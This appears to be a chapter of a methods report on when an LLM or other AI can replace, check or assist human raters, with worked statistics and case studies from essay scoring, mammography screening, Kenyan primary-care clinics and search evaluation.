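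The researchers compared numerical answers rather than use an LLM judge, which they saw as an extra source of error. Some problems with the labels remained. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, so the answer key had to allow for different choices.

The original key would probably have lowered the strongest model's score the most, since weaker models were more likely to fail those problems anyway. Anyone testing a model that may be better than the raters should therefore have experts recheck the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the model. The experts should also recheck some of the agreements, because rechecking only the model's apparent errors can raise its score but never lower it.

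### Why high agreement is not enough

Even if the labels are sound and an LLM judge agrees with 85% of them, the judge's average score can be off by up to 15 points in either direction (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*). The error depends on how much the judge's mistakes cancel out.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are correct and a judge grades 150 of the 1,000 wrongly. If it wrongly passes 75 and wrongly fails 75, it passes 700 answers, and the average score is the correct 70%. The score would be 85% if all 150 mistakes were wrong passes, and 55% if they were all wrong fails.

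To put this in symbols, count a correct answer as the positive outcome. Let *b* be the true share of correct answers, *p* the judge's sensitivity and *q* its specificity:

agreement = *bp* + (1 − *b*)*q*

bias = (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*) − *b*(1 − *p*)

The bias is the share of wrong passes minus the share of wrong fails. The agreement rate only fixes their sum.

The error in a comparison between two systems can be twice the error in a single system's score, because a judge may overrate one system and underrate the other. At 85% agreement, the ranking of two systems is guaranteed only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. Leading models often differ by a few points at most, and guaranteeing their order would take agreement above 99%.

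These are worst cases, but there is reason to expect trouble when the judge is weaker than the systems it judges. If a system gets a question right that the judge gets wrong, the judge marks the answer as a mistake. Dorner and colleagues ranked ten leading models on a broad knowledge test, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key. Those answers were right 79% of the time, but the resulting ranking was very different from the true one.

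The judge in *EuroExec*, DeepSeek V4 Pro, distorted the results less. It ranked the six models in the same order as the experts but exaggerated the gaps between them. On the five-point rubric, it gave the best model 4.54 and the worst 2.72, while the experts gave them 4.14 and 3.04. Such a judge would be good enough for choosing a model, but not for deciding which models meet a minimum standard of 3, because it would fail a model that the experts scored above 3.

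The judge's rankings also correlated better with individual experts' rankings (0.47 to 0.51) than the experts' did with each other (0.34 to 0.43). Arnal and colleagues attribute this to the judge's exaggerated scores, but stretching a scale does not by itself change a ranking. The judge's verdicts may instead contain less random variation. A more consistent rater will agree with each noisy expert better than another noisy expert does, even if that rater is biased.

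A human-graded sample can correct bias in a model judge's average score. But Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, this correction at best halves the number of human labels needed.

### The alternative annotator test

Another difficulty with agreement figures is that nobody knows what figure is good enough, since people do not perfectly match their own majority either. The alternative annotator test from Calderon and colleagues sets the bar by what people achieve. A model passes if it represents the group about as well as individual members do, after an allowance for its lower cost. The test has six steps:

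1. Have at least three people and the model judge the same random sample of items. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough, although a small cost allowance can require 150.

2. Leave out one person. On each item, give that person and the model a score equal to the share of the remaining people who gave the same verdict. For numerical ratings, use the distance from the others' ratings instead.

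3. Calculate how often the model's score is at least as high as the person's (ρ_model) and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's (ρ_person). Ties count for both.

4. Allow for cost. Because a model is cheaper, it may fall short of the person by a margin ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are trained workers or students, and 0.1 if they are crowd workers. A one-sided paired t-test then checks whether ρ_person − ρ_model is reliably below ε.

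5. Repeat this for each person, then correct for multiple tests, because every extra test is another chance of a lucky win. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest. The *k*-th has to be no larger than 0.05*k* / (*m* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*)). The model wins against everyone up to the last p-value that meets its limit.

6. Divide the number of wins by the number of people to get the winning rate, ω. The model passes if ω is at least 0.5.

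Suppose three doctors, Ana, Ben and Carla, and a model each mark 100 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. On 18 replies the model contradicts all three doctors. On another 24, one doctor disagrees with the other two and the model sides with the pair. The lone doctor is Ana on 2 of these, Ben on 8 and Carla on 14. All the remaining replies produce ties. With ε at 0.2, the results are:

| Doctor left out | Doctor closer to the other two | Model closer | Ties | ρ_person − ρ_model | p-value | Limit | Does the model win? |
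|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18 | 2 | 80 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.027 | No |
| Ben | 18 | 8 | 74 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.018 | No |
| Carla | 18 | 14 | 68 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.009 | Yes |

For Ana, ρ_person is 0.98 and ρ_model is 0.82. The gap of 0.16 is below the margin, but so close to it that, with 100 replies, the difference could be due to chance. Ben's p-value would count as a win in a single test, but not after the correction. The model therefore beats only one of the three doctors and fails the test.

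With 200 replies in the same proportions, the model would also beat Ben and pass with a winning rate of two thirds. Yet each doctor is closer to the other two more often than the model is. Passing with this margin shows that the model's shortfall is within what the user agreed to accept for a cheaper rater, not that it is as good as the doctors.

The margin therefore matters a lot. In Calderon and colleagues' data, nearly every model passed on every dataset when the margin ε was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. They suggest the widest margin for experts, who cost the most, but mistakes in expert work often do the most harm. They accept any margin the user can justify, and a hospital could reasonably set it at zero.

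Passing the test also shows only how the model compares with one person at a time. If each of three doctors is right 80% of the time and the model 82%, the model is better than any single doctor but worse than their majority vote, which would be right about 90% of the time if their errors were independent. An organisation that now relies on a majority vote of three people should compare the model with that vote.

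### Results and later criticism

Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, the source of the well-known 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people. Each expert had judged only about 82 of the MT-Bench items, which made wins harder to establish.

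Those models are now old, but the results also varied within a single task. On images of skin lesions, all the models passed when judging colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. An organisation should therefore test each criterion separately.

A judge can also pass the test without doing anything useful. When experts rated whether summaries were consistent with their source, 89% of the ratings were 5 out of 5. The small model Mistral 7B passed on this criterion because it also gave mostly 5s, while better models failed. A judge that always answered 5 would pass too. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels. The problem matters for safety screening, where nearly everything may be safe. A simple precaution is to check whether a dummy judge that always gives the most common verdict would pass.

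The test also needs each person to judge many items. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 raters judge only ten pairs each, too few to run the test for each rater, so it reported the average of ρ_model instead. That standard is much easier to meet because ties count in the model's favour. The model in the doctors example averages 0.82 but still fails the test.

Omar and colleagues, who include all three people who created the original test, redesigned it for such cases. Their version repeatedly draws three human verdicts per item at random, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement before and after. The model passes if the data show that agreement falls by no more than 10% of the human disagreement. For example, if people reach an alpha of 0.6, their disagreement is 0.4, so alpha may fall by at most 0.04.

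They ran the test with 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 35.3% of the 201 pairings of model and dataset, or 47.3% when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed at judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on datasets about persuasion, loneliness or hate speech.

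One image dataset had independent correct labels, so the researchers could check whether the models that passed the test were as accurate as people. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence for the test, though it comes from only one task with clear answers. Neither version of the test can detect mistakes that the model shares with the human raters, since both use human agreement as the standard.

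### The argument for replacing a member of a group

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest statistical case for replacement. It covers tasks that estimate a group's average opinion, such as what share of women would find a comment toxic. One woman's answer gives her own view, which is a noisy estimate of the group's.

If 70% of the group would call the comment toxic, one member's yes or no, used as an estimate of that share, has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A model that always estimates 50% is off by 20 points, so its squared error is 0.04, about the same as averaging five members' answers. A model can therefore estimate the group's view more accurately than a single member's answer, even with little information about the group.

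Amin and colleagues tested this on 120 online comments, each with direct verdicts from at least 50 people in the target group. One estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five people's own verdicts. The model's advantage shrinks as more people take part, because averaging their verdicts reduces the effect of individual variation, while asking the model repeatedly does not remove a bias such as underrating toxicity.

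The models' errors also grew for smaller and more narrowly defined groups. People did better than most models at predicting how men and non-binary people would differ on particular comments. Turning on a model's reasoning mode sometimes made its estimates worse, apparently because the model started applying a definition of toxicity instead of predicting what the group would say.

This supports using a model in place of a few raters when the goal is a group average and the budget is small. Amin and colleagues still want regular human audits, partly because a model that settles on a biased estimate can entrench a uniform picture of a group.

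### Circularity, minority views and responsibility

Circularity arises when a model judges work that it or a similar model helped to produce. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) warned that a search system could get a perfect score if the same model both chose the results and graded them. Systems that worked differently, for example by matching keywords, might score lower as a result.

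*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) describes a case from TREC 2024, a contest for search systems, in which people and an LLM judge called UMBRELA both graded the results. Across all 75 entries, the two resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.89, and an earlier analysis had concluded that the model could replace the human assessors. Among the top 20 entries, however, the correlation was only 0.51. One team had tried to exploit automatic grading by ranking its results according to GPT-4o's relevance judgements. UMBRELA ranked that team's entry 5th, while people ranked it 28th.

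Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every entry used UMBRELA to sort its results. Twelve entries scored above 0.95 out of 1 when UMBRELA graded them, but only between 0.68 and 0.72 on human labels. Among the top five, the UMBRELA and human rankings had a correlation of −0.40. People had graded only 27 of the searches, so some of the disagreement at the top may be noise, but noise does not explain the inflated scores.

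The sorting did improve the results by human standards, so UMBRELA was useful as part of a search system. But this gives every developer a reason to build it into their system, and once they do, it can no longer measure their progress. Clarke and Dietz conclude that only people can supply the standard. This is convincing for search, which is meant to help people, but it doesn't apply to physics problems, where a calculation can show that the experts are wrong.

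Calderon and colleagues prove that when verdicts are categories, the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's verdict, so a model can get a perfect score while ignoring everyone who disagrees. They note that a single rater, often from an underrepresented group, may be the only one who recognises a message as hateful.

In ratings of chatbot safety, Omar and colleagues found that four models passed the test against the full pool of raters, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. Testing each group separately reveals such failures, provided that each group has at least three raters per item. Studies of disagreement among raters can use a stricter version of the test, which also fails models that make the panel agree too much.

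Better statistics cannot determine who should be responsible for a verdict. A student who fails an exam, or a patient whose case a reviewer dismisses, may be entitled to a reason from someone with the power to change the decision. Amin and colleagues accept that in some high-stakes settings, direct judgement by the people affected may matter more than accuracy. People can take responsibility for verdicts without rating every item. An exam board, for example, can do so for marks its members did not award, as long as it tests the marking, hears appeals and can overturn the result. This provides much more protection than having a person sign every verdict without examining it.

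### Choosing replacement, a check or neither

In the table below, "low stakes" means a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. "Check" means people keep the decision and the model's verdict only prompts them to look again. A model that fails as a replacement can still be a useful check if it catches errors that people miss.

| Is there a correct answer? | Test result | Low stakes | High stakes |
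|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, and experts can verify it | At least as accurate as the people or panel it would replace | Replace | Check; replace only with no cost allowance, a named person responsible and human appeals |
| Yes, and experts can verify it | Less accurate | Check if it catches errors people miss; otherwise no use | Check if it catches errors people miss; otherwise no use |
| No, but people agree fairly well (alpha of 0.2 or more) | Passes overall and in every group that matters | Replace some raters and keep others | Check |
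| No, but people agree fairly well | Passes overall but fails in one group | Check, with members of that group among the raters | No use until it passes in that group |
| No, but people agree fairly well | Fails overall | Check if people find its objections useful; otherwise no use | No use |
| No, and people barely agree | A pass means little | No use until the criteria are clearer | No use |
| Either | Any result, but a similar model helped to produce the work | Check, preferably with an unrelated model | No use; find an unrelated model and test it |

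## Using a model as an independent second reader

Where a model is not allowed to replace people, it can still judge every item alongside them to show where their judgements differ. Breast screening programmes and exam boards have long used pairs of people in this way. Using a model for the second reading costs much less, but someone still has to settle the disagreements, so the saving depends on how many there are.

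### How the procedure works

The person and the model receive the same material and criteria, and neither sees the other's verdict. If the software sorts a marker's queue by the model's score, or highlights a sentence the model flagged as a problem, the marker knows roughly what the model concluded and may no longer judge independently. The software should also lock the person's verdict before comparing the two, because a marker who can still revise it may do so just to avoid a dispute.

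The organisation then compares the two verdicts using a rule chosen in advance. On a yes-or-no question, any difference counts as a disagreement. On a scale, the organisation decides how large a gap counts, such as more than half a point out of 6. Disputed items go to an adjudicator who has not judged them before. The model also needs a way to decline items it cannot judge, such as a blank answer or an unreadable scan, and these should go straight to a second person.

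Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a January 2026 working paper for England's exam regulator, compares this procedure with other ways of using AI in marking. If a person reviews every mark that a model gives, the exam board saves no work, and the reviewer may be anchored by the model's mark or approve it without much thought. Marking in parallel avoids the anchoring, but the adjudicator has to understand the likely errors of both people and models, and that knowledge is hard to apply when the source of each verdict is hidden. One compromise is to reveal the sources only after the adjudicator has reached a provisional decision.

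Williamson also notes that an LLM may give the same answer different marks on different occasions. With an LLM as second reader, the choice of items for another look would depend partly on chance. Running the model several times and averaging its scores would reduce this problem at little cost.

### Three rules for combining two verdicts

Suppose a person and a model each check the same 1,000 cases, of which 100 are faulty. The person catches 80 of the faulty cases (a sensitivity of 80%) and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 sound ones (a specificity of 95%). The model catches 85 faulty cases (a sensitivity of 85%) and wrongly flags 90 sound ones (a specificity of 90%).

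If the person and the model make independent errors, the model catches 85% of the 20 faulty cases that the person misses, which is 17. Acting whenever either of them flags a case then catches 97 faulty cases, but it also produces about 131 false alarms, because the two rarely flag the same sound case. Acting only when both flag a case catches 68 faulty cases, with about 5 false alarms. Under the third rule, an adjudicator reviews every disagreement, which adds about 155 reviews, 29 of faulty cases and 126 of sound ones.

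The table also shows what happens if the model misses 10 of the 20 items the person missed, instead of 3. False alarms are independent in both versions.

| Rule | Faulty cases caught, independent errors | Faulty cases caught, shared misses | False alarms | Extra looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80 | 80 | 45 | 0 |
| Model alone | 85 | 85 | 90 | 0 |
| Act if either flags | 97 | 90 | 131 | 0 |
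| Act only if both flag | 68 | 75 | 5 | 0 |
| Adjudicate, with an adjudicator who is always right | 97 | 90 | 5 | 155, or 141 with shared misses |
| Adjudicate, with an adjudicator as good as the first person | 91 | 87 | 11 | 155, or 141 with shared misses |

In general, let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the two sensitivities and *m* the share of faulty cases that both readers miss:

caught if either flags = 1 − *m*

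caught only if both flag = *s*₁ + *s*₂ − 1 + *m*

The "either" rule flags an item when at least one reader flags it, and the "both" rule flags it only when both do. If each reader's total number of misses stays the same, each additional miss they share means one fewer catch under the "either" rule and one more under the "both" rule. Overlapping errors therefore do the most harm when the model is there to catch what the person misses.

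The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The "either" rule catches 17 more faulty cases than the person alone but raises 86 more false alarms, or about five for each extra catch. That is worthwhile when a false alarm takes a few minutes to resolve and a miss could injure someone. The "both" rule makes sense when the flag itself does harm, as when a university accuses a student of cheating.

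Adjudication can reduce both misses and false alarms. In the example, an adjudicator as good as the first person adds 11 catches and removes 34 false alarms compared with that person alone. This takes 155 extra readings, compared with 1,000 if a second person read everything. But these figures optimistically assume that the adjudicator's errors are independent of both readers' errors and that disputed cases are no harder than the rest. If the adjudicator always sides with the first person, the results are the same as that person's alone, with 80 catches and 45 false alarms.

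### What agreement hides

Disagreements cannot reveal the errors that both readers make. If the readers tend to miss the same faults, the number of disagreements in the example falls from 155 to 141, so they appear more reliable even though the number of faulty cases they both pass rises from 3 to 10.

Ecologists estimate how many animals they failed to catch in two rounds of trapping, and the same method can estimate how many faulty cases two readers both missed. It multiplies the number of faulty cases that only the person found by the number that only the model found, then divides by the number that both found. When the readers' errors are independent, this gives 12 × 17 / 68 = 3, which is correct. When the readers share blind spots, it gives 5 × 10 / 75, or less than 1, although they both missed 10. Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate lower even though more faults go unnoticed.

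The only direct remedy is to have someone examine cases that both readers passed. The example with shared misses has about 780 of these. A random check of 100 would find one faulty case on average and none about a quarter of the time, so a small check that finds no faulty cases is weak evidence that the two readers complement each other.

### Essay marking: checking a mark or adding to it

In 2008 ETS, the American organisation that runs the GRE admissions test for graduate study, introduced a program called e-rater alongside the people who mark the test's essays. E-rater is not a language model, but measures features such as organisation, grammar, spelling and vocabulary, and weights them to predict the score a person would give.

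*Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring* (Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani) compared scores from e-rater, an automated essay scorer, with those of trained raters. On essays about a general issue, e-rater's scores correlated with a person's at 0.79, while two people's scores correlated at 0.74. On essays that criticise an argument, people agreed with each other slightly better than with e-rater, at 0.79 against 0.76.

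Before 2008, at least two people scored each essay out of 6. ETS considered replacing one of them with e-rater but chose a more cautious rule, which Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe. Under this rule, e-rater's score is used to check the human score but never counts towards the mark. One person scores the essay, and if e-rater's score is within half a point, the person's score stands. If the gap is larger, a second person scores the essay and the mark is the average of the two human scores.

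ETS chose this rule because e-rater and human raters differed systematically on some groups. Attali and colleagues found that e-rater gave issue essays from mainland China an average score of 3.74, while human raters gave them 3.29. On argument essays by African American test takers, e-rater's average was about 3.1 and the human average was about 3.3. The researchers suspect that the gap for China arose because coaching schools taught students to memorise long passages of correct but generic prose. Human raters mark down off-topic text, but e-rater could not recognise it.

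Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, looked for deeper causes of the score differences and found that people seemed to follow conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. For example, a person might take most of the marks off an essay that ignores the question, while e-rater might still give it points for grammar and vocabulary. They also concluded that the check had kept these differences from harming anyone's final score.

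ETS lets two people differ by up to a full point before it calls in a third. The limit for e-rater was half a point, which was strict enough that no group showed a worrying difference. Under that limit, however, Ramineni and colleagues expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to still need a second person. Human readings per essay would therefore fall from two to between 1.4 and 1.5, a reduction of less than a third.

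Bridgeman tested how accurate the checked marks were, using 5,950 people who had taken the writing test twice. The standard was each person's final mark from one sitting, based on at least four human ratings. He compared it with marks from the other sitting, calculated in four ways. Monaghan and Bridgeman, in *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores*, give the results:

| How each essay was scored | Within half a point of the standard | Within one point |
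|---|---|---|
| One person | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| One person, checked by e-rater | 75.5% | 93.9% |
| Two people | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One person's score combined with e-rater's | 77.7% | 94.2% |

On the half-point measure, the check recovered about 70% of the benefit of a second human reader. The differences are small partly because people write better on some days than others, which limits every method. Averages over all test takers are also weak evidence about the groups on which e-rater was biased.

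The last row is the argument for contributory scoring, in which the machine's score becomes part of the mark. In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) compared six ways of calculating the score and argued for replacing the check with this method. The GRE now works this way, according to *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, a guide from the test-preparation company PrepScholar. If the person and e-rater closely agree, the mark is the average of their scores. Otherwise, a second person scores the essay and the mark is the average of the two human scores.

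Averaging uses small differences between the two scores that a check ignores, but it also lets small biases into the mark. If ETS had averaged the two scores on the issue essays from mainland China, the group's mean would have risen by about 0.2 points. Sending the essays with the largest gaps to a second person would have reduced the increase but not removed it.

When a model is used to check human scores, bias in the model mostly costs money. In Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014), *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, ETS researchers deliberately biased e-rater. The need for adjudication rose by 5% to 8%, but the final writing scores agreed better with all-human scoring, probably because a worse checker disagrees with the human score more often, so more people are brought in to score.

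England's exam regulator, Ofqual, allows AI to check marks but not to replace markers. Ofqual (2024) ruled that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its regulations, which require human judgement in marking decisions. It also cited the risks of bias, inaccuracy and lack of transparency, but saw opportunities for AI to complement and quality-assure human marking. Ofqual updated its policy paper in July 2026, but its regulatory approach remains the same, according to its notice of the change, reposted in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

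In a working paper, Williamson calls quality assurance a promising use but asks for evidence specific to each qualification. Williamson also recommends monitoring whether the check flags some groups' answers more often, for instance because of how they use language. A check like ETS's original one seems to fit well within the English rules, because a person determines every mark. It is less clear whether averaging human and machine marks fits, because the machine is not the sole marker but does change the result.

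### Mammography: the strongest trial

The best evidence on AI readers comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. Its AI is an image classifier trained to find signs of cancer in mammograms, not a language model, so the results are weak evidence of how well an LLM would judge text. But they show what an AI reader can achieve in a working service, measured by outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion of its verdicts.

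Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and it marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University explains. The AI was therefore not a blind second reader. The trial combined routing with assistance, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last one. They are a good measure of what screening missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026 for nearly 106,000 women. The figures, with cancer as the positive outcome, were:

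| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is just below 1.20, so the trial narrowly met its standard. A press release carried by ecancer announced that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but the trial does not establish a reduction, because the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference.

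The evidence for the gain in sensitivity is stronger, with a p-value of 0.031. There were also fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but the researchers report these counts only descriptively.

Radiologists also had much less reading to do. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites earlier MASAI results of 44% less screen reading and 29% more cancers detected. The 44% reduction works out to about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2.

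The trial has not shown how many of the extra cancers found with AI would ever have caused symptoms. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers therefore would not have appeared during the follow-up period. Some would have been diagnosed later, when they were harder to treat, and others might never have caused symptoms. Harmless cancers are probably not the majority, because sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for the earliest kind, which is still confined to where it began. Longer follow-up would give a clearer answer.

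### Clinics in Nairobi: a language model that raises alerts

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues tested a language model in a similar role at Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. The tool, AI Consult, was built on GPT-4o. Whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the model reviews everything entered so far. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician may open. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

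AI Consult differs from a true second reader because the model sees the clinician's decision before judging it, which could bias its judgement. The clinician who made the original decision, not a separate adjudicator, then settles any disagreement, often while the patient waits.

Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to use the tool. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians who had it, with 95% intervals.

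| Type of error | First month | Following seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% (5% to 27%) | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Ordering tests | 14% (3% to 24%) | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

In the later period, the tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits and one diagnostic error for every 18. Diagnosis and treatment improved after clinicians began to act on the alerts. At first, 35% to 40% of their visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as for colleagues whose alerts ran silently in the background. Penda made the tool faster, had experienced users coach their colleagues, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the silent group.

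Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. In the group with the tool, the share of visits where the model first rated some part of the record red fell from 45% to 35%, while it did not fall in the group without it. Eleven weeks is too short to show whether relying on such a tool eventually erodes skill.

The study did not show that patients recovered better with the AI. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. The study was too small to detect an effect of that size, and about 60% of patients did not answer.

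The reduction in errors has its own uncertainties:

- The physicians saw only written records. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be better record-keeping rather than better care.
- Physicians often disagreed about whether a record contained an error, with a kappa of only 0.22 to 0.29.
- OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

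When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the records instead, its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. The researchers suggest that clinicians who write notes under one model's supervision may write notes that another model rates favourably. An organisation that uses a model to check its staff should therefore not rely on a similar model to measure whether the checking worked.

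The study also shows how much a model and a clinician can miss together. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the model's final verdict on treatment was red, so the alerts were informative. But they also found them in 34% of visits where the final verdict was green. For tests, the verdict did not help predict errors, which physicians found in about 30% of visits whether it was red or green. The physicians' own inconsistency probably inflates the green figures, but a green verdict clearly did not mean that the care was sound.

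Penda's safety reports describe three cases from the AI group in which the model failed to suggest a safer course, including one where a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. In other cases, the record lacked the detail needed to spot the problem. The reports found no case where the model's advice caused harm.

The paper also describes two deaths that correct use of the tool might have prevented. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate saw a clinician without access to the tool, so the clinician couldn't see the several red alerts the model raised in the background. In the other case, a clinician in the AI group treated an infant with low oxygen levels during the first month. The model also raised red alerts for the infant, but the display was unreliable at the time and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

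### When alerts cancel the benefit

People are less likely to read a model's alerts when most of them are wrong. In the example of 1,000 cases, the model flags about 103 cases that the person passed, and 17 of those alerts are correct, or one in six. If only 10 of the 1,000 cases were faulty, the same model would still raise about 96 such alerts, but fewer than two would be correct. A model that performs well on a test set with many faulty cases can therefore become a nuisance in a service where faults are rare.

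Suppose reviewers act on only 30% of the correct alerts. The gain in the original example drops from 17 extra catches to 5. If they also read less carefully because they expect the model to catch their mistakes, and find 73 faulty cases themselves instead of 80, the alerts add about 7. That brings the total back to the 80 they would have found without the model, and they still have to deal with the false alerts.

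Penda ran into this problem during testing. The model raised red alerts about missing patient-history details that clinicians there did not normally record, so Penda relaxed the standard. In another early version, acknowledging one alert could trigger the next, trapping clinicians in a series of pop-ups. Even after these changes, some clinicians complained of too many alerts, and those who ignored the most red alerts slipped back towards the end of the study.

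Alerts also take time when people act on them. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. The tool prevented one treatment error in every 14 visits, so preventing each one took very roughly 48 minutes of a clinician's time, although the tool also prevented other kinds of error in that time. A clinic with spare capacity might gladly accept the longer visits, but in one with a full waiting room the extra time comes from other patients.

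Running the model silently for a few weeks lets an organisation estimate how many alerts each reviewer would get in a day. Penda used its silent mode to compare the two groups of clinicians, but the same records can also provide this estimate. If an independent person then judges a random sample of those alerts, the organisation can estimate how many are correct and raise the threshold until reviewers have time to read them all. It should also count the faulty cases that the higher threshold lets through, since fewer alerts may mean more missed faults.

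## Deciding case by case whose verdict counts

With a second reader, a person still judges every item. Routing reduces that work because the model judges every item and people take over only those on which its confidence is low.

The gain or loss compared with the model alone is:

gain = share of items that go to people × (people's accuracy on those items − the model's accuracy on those items)

The formula does not include people's overall accuracy, so reviewers who are worse than the model on average can still help if they are better on the items where its confidence is low. If they are worse on those items too, routing those items to them lowers accuracy.

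Building such a pipeline takes four steps: obtain a confidence score for each verdict, calibrate the scores on items with reference labels, choose the threshold below which people take over, and test that threshold on fresh items.

### Obtaining a confidence score

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. Researchers test the stated confidence with the AUROC, which measures how often a random correct verdict has higher confidence than a random wrong one. It is 0.5 for an uninformative score and 1 for a perfect one. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, measured 0.55 when GPT-4 Turbo chose between two chatbot answers and stated its confidence. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, got 0.48 to 0.50 from a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, so its stated confidence did not help separate correct verdicts from wrong ones.

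Another method is to ask the model the same question 20 or 50 times and use the share of answers that match the most common one. This takes more compute, and it fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

Jung and colleagues vary the prompt between repeats. Before each verdict, they show the model a few past choices by one human rater, using up to five raters in total. Confidence is high when these simulated raters agree. The AUROC for GPT-4 Turbo rose from 0.55 to 0.72 on the same questions.

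Badshah and colleagues have the model compare each pair of answers in both orders, then average the probabilities it assigns to each verdict. If a judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 65%, which shows less confidence than the first order alone. The method needs access to those probabilities, which not every provider offers.

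Self-report is sometimes the better choice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues averaged GPT-5 mini's stated confidence over repeated answers and got an AUROC of about 0.8 on a mixed set of questions, compared with about 0.7 for agreement among the answers. It is worth trying several scores on one's own items before relying on any of them.

### Calibrating the score and choosing a threshold

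Raw confidence scores are usually too high. In Xu and colleagues' data, stated confidence differed from accuracy by about 18 points on average. Two standard corrections are fitted to items with known answers. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts each raw score into an expected accuracy, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. On new items, they cut the average gap to about 5 and 8 points, respectively.

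Neither correction can fix a score that fails to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. If a judge reports 95% confidence on everything and is right 80% of the time, calibration turns every 95% into 80%, which still gives no basis for choosing which items to send to a person. Calibration also leaves the order of the items essentially unchanged, so the same tenth look most doubtful before and after. Calibration matters when someone wants to read the threshold as an accuracy or compare the model's confidence with a person's.

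To choose the threshold, sort the labelled items by confidence and compare people with the model in each band. Suppose a model and a group of reviewers both judge 1,000 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe:

| Model's confidence | Replies | Model right | People right | Correct in total if people take this band and all lower ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 50 | 54% | 72% | 890 |
| 60% to 75% | 100 | 68% | 76% | 898 |
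| 75% to 90% | 250 | 84% | 80% | 888 |
| Above 90% | 600 | 96% | 85% | 822 |

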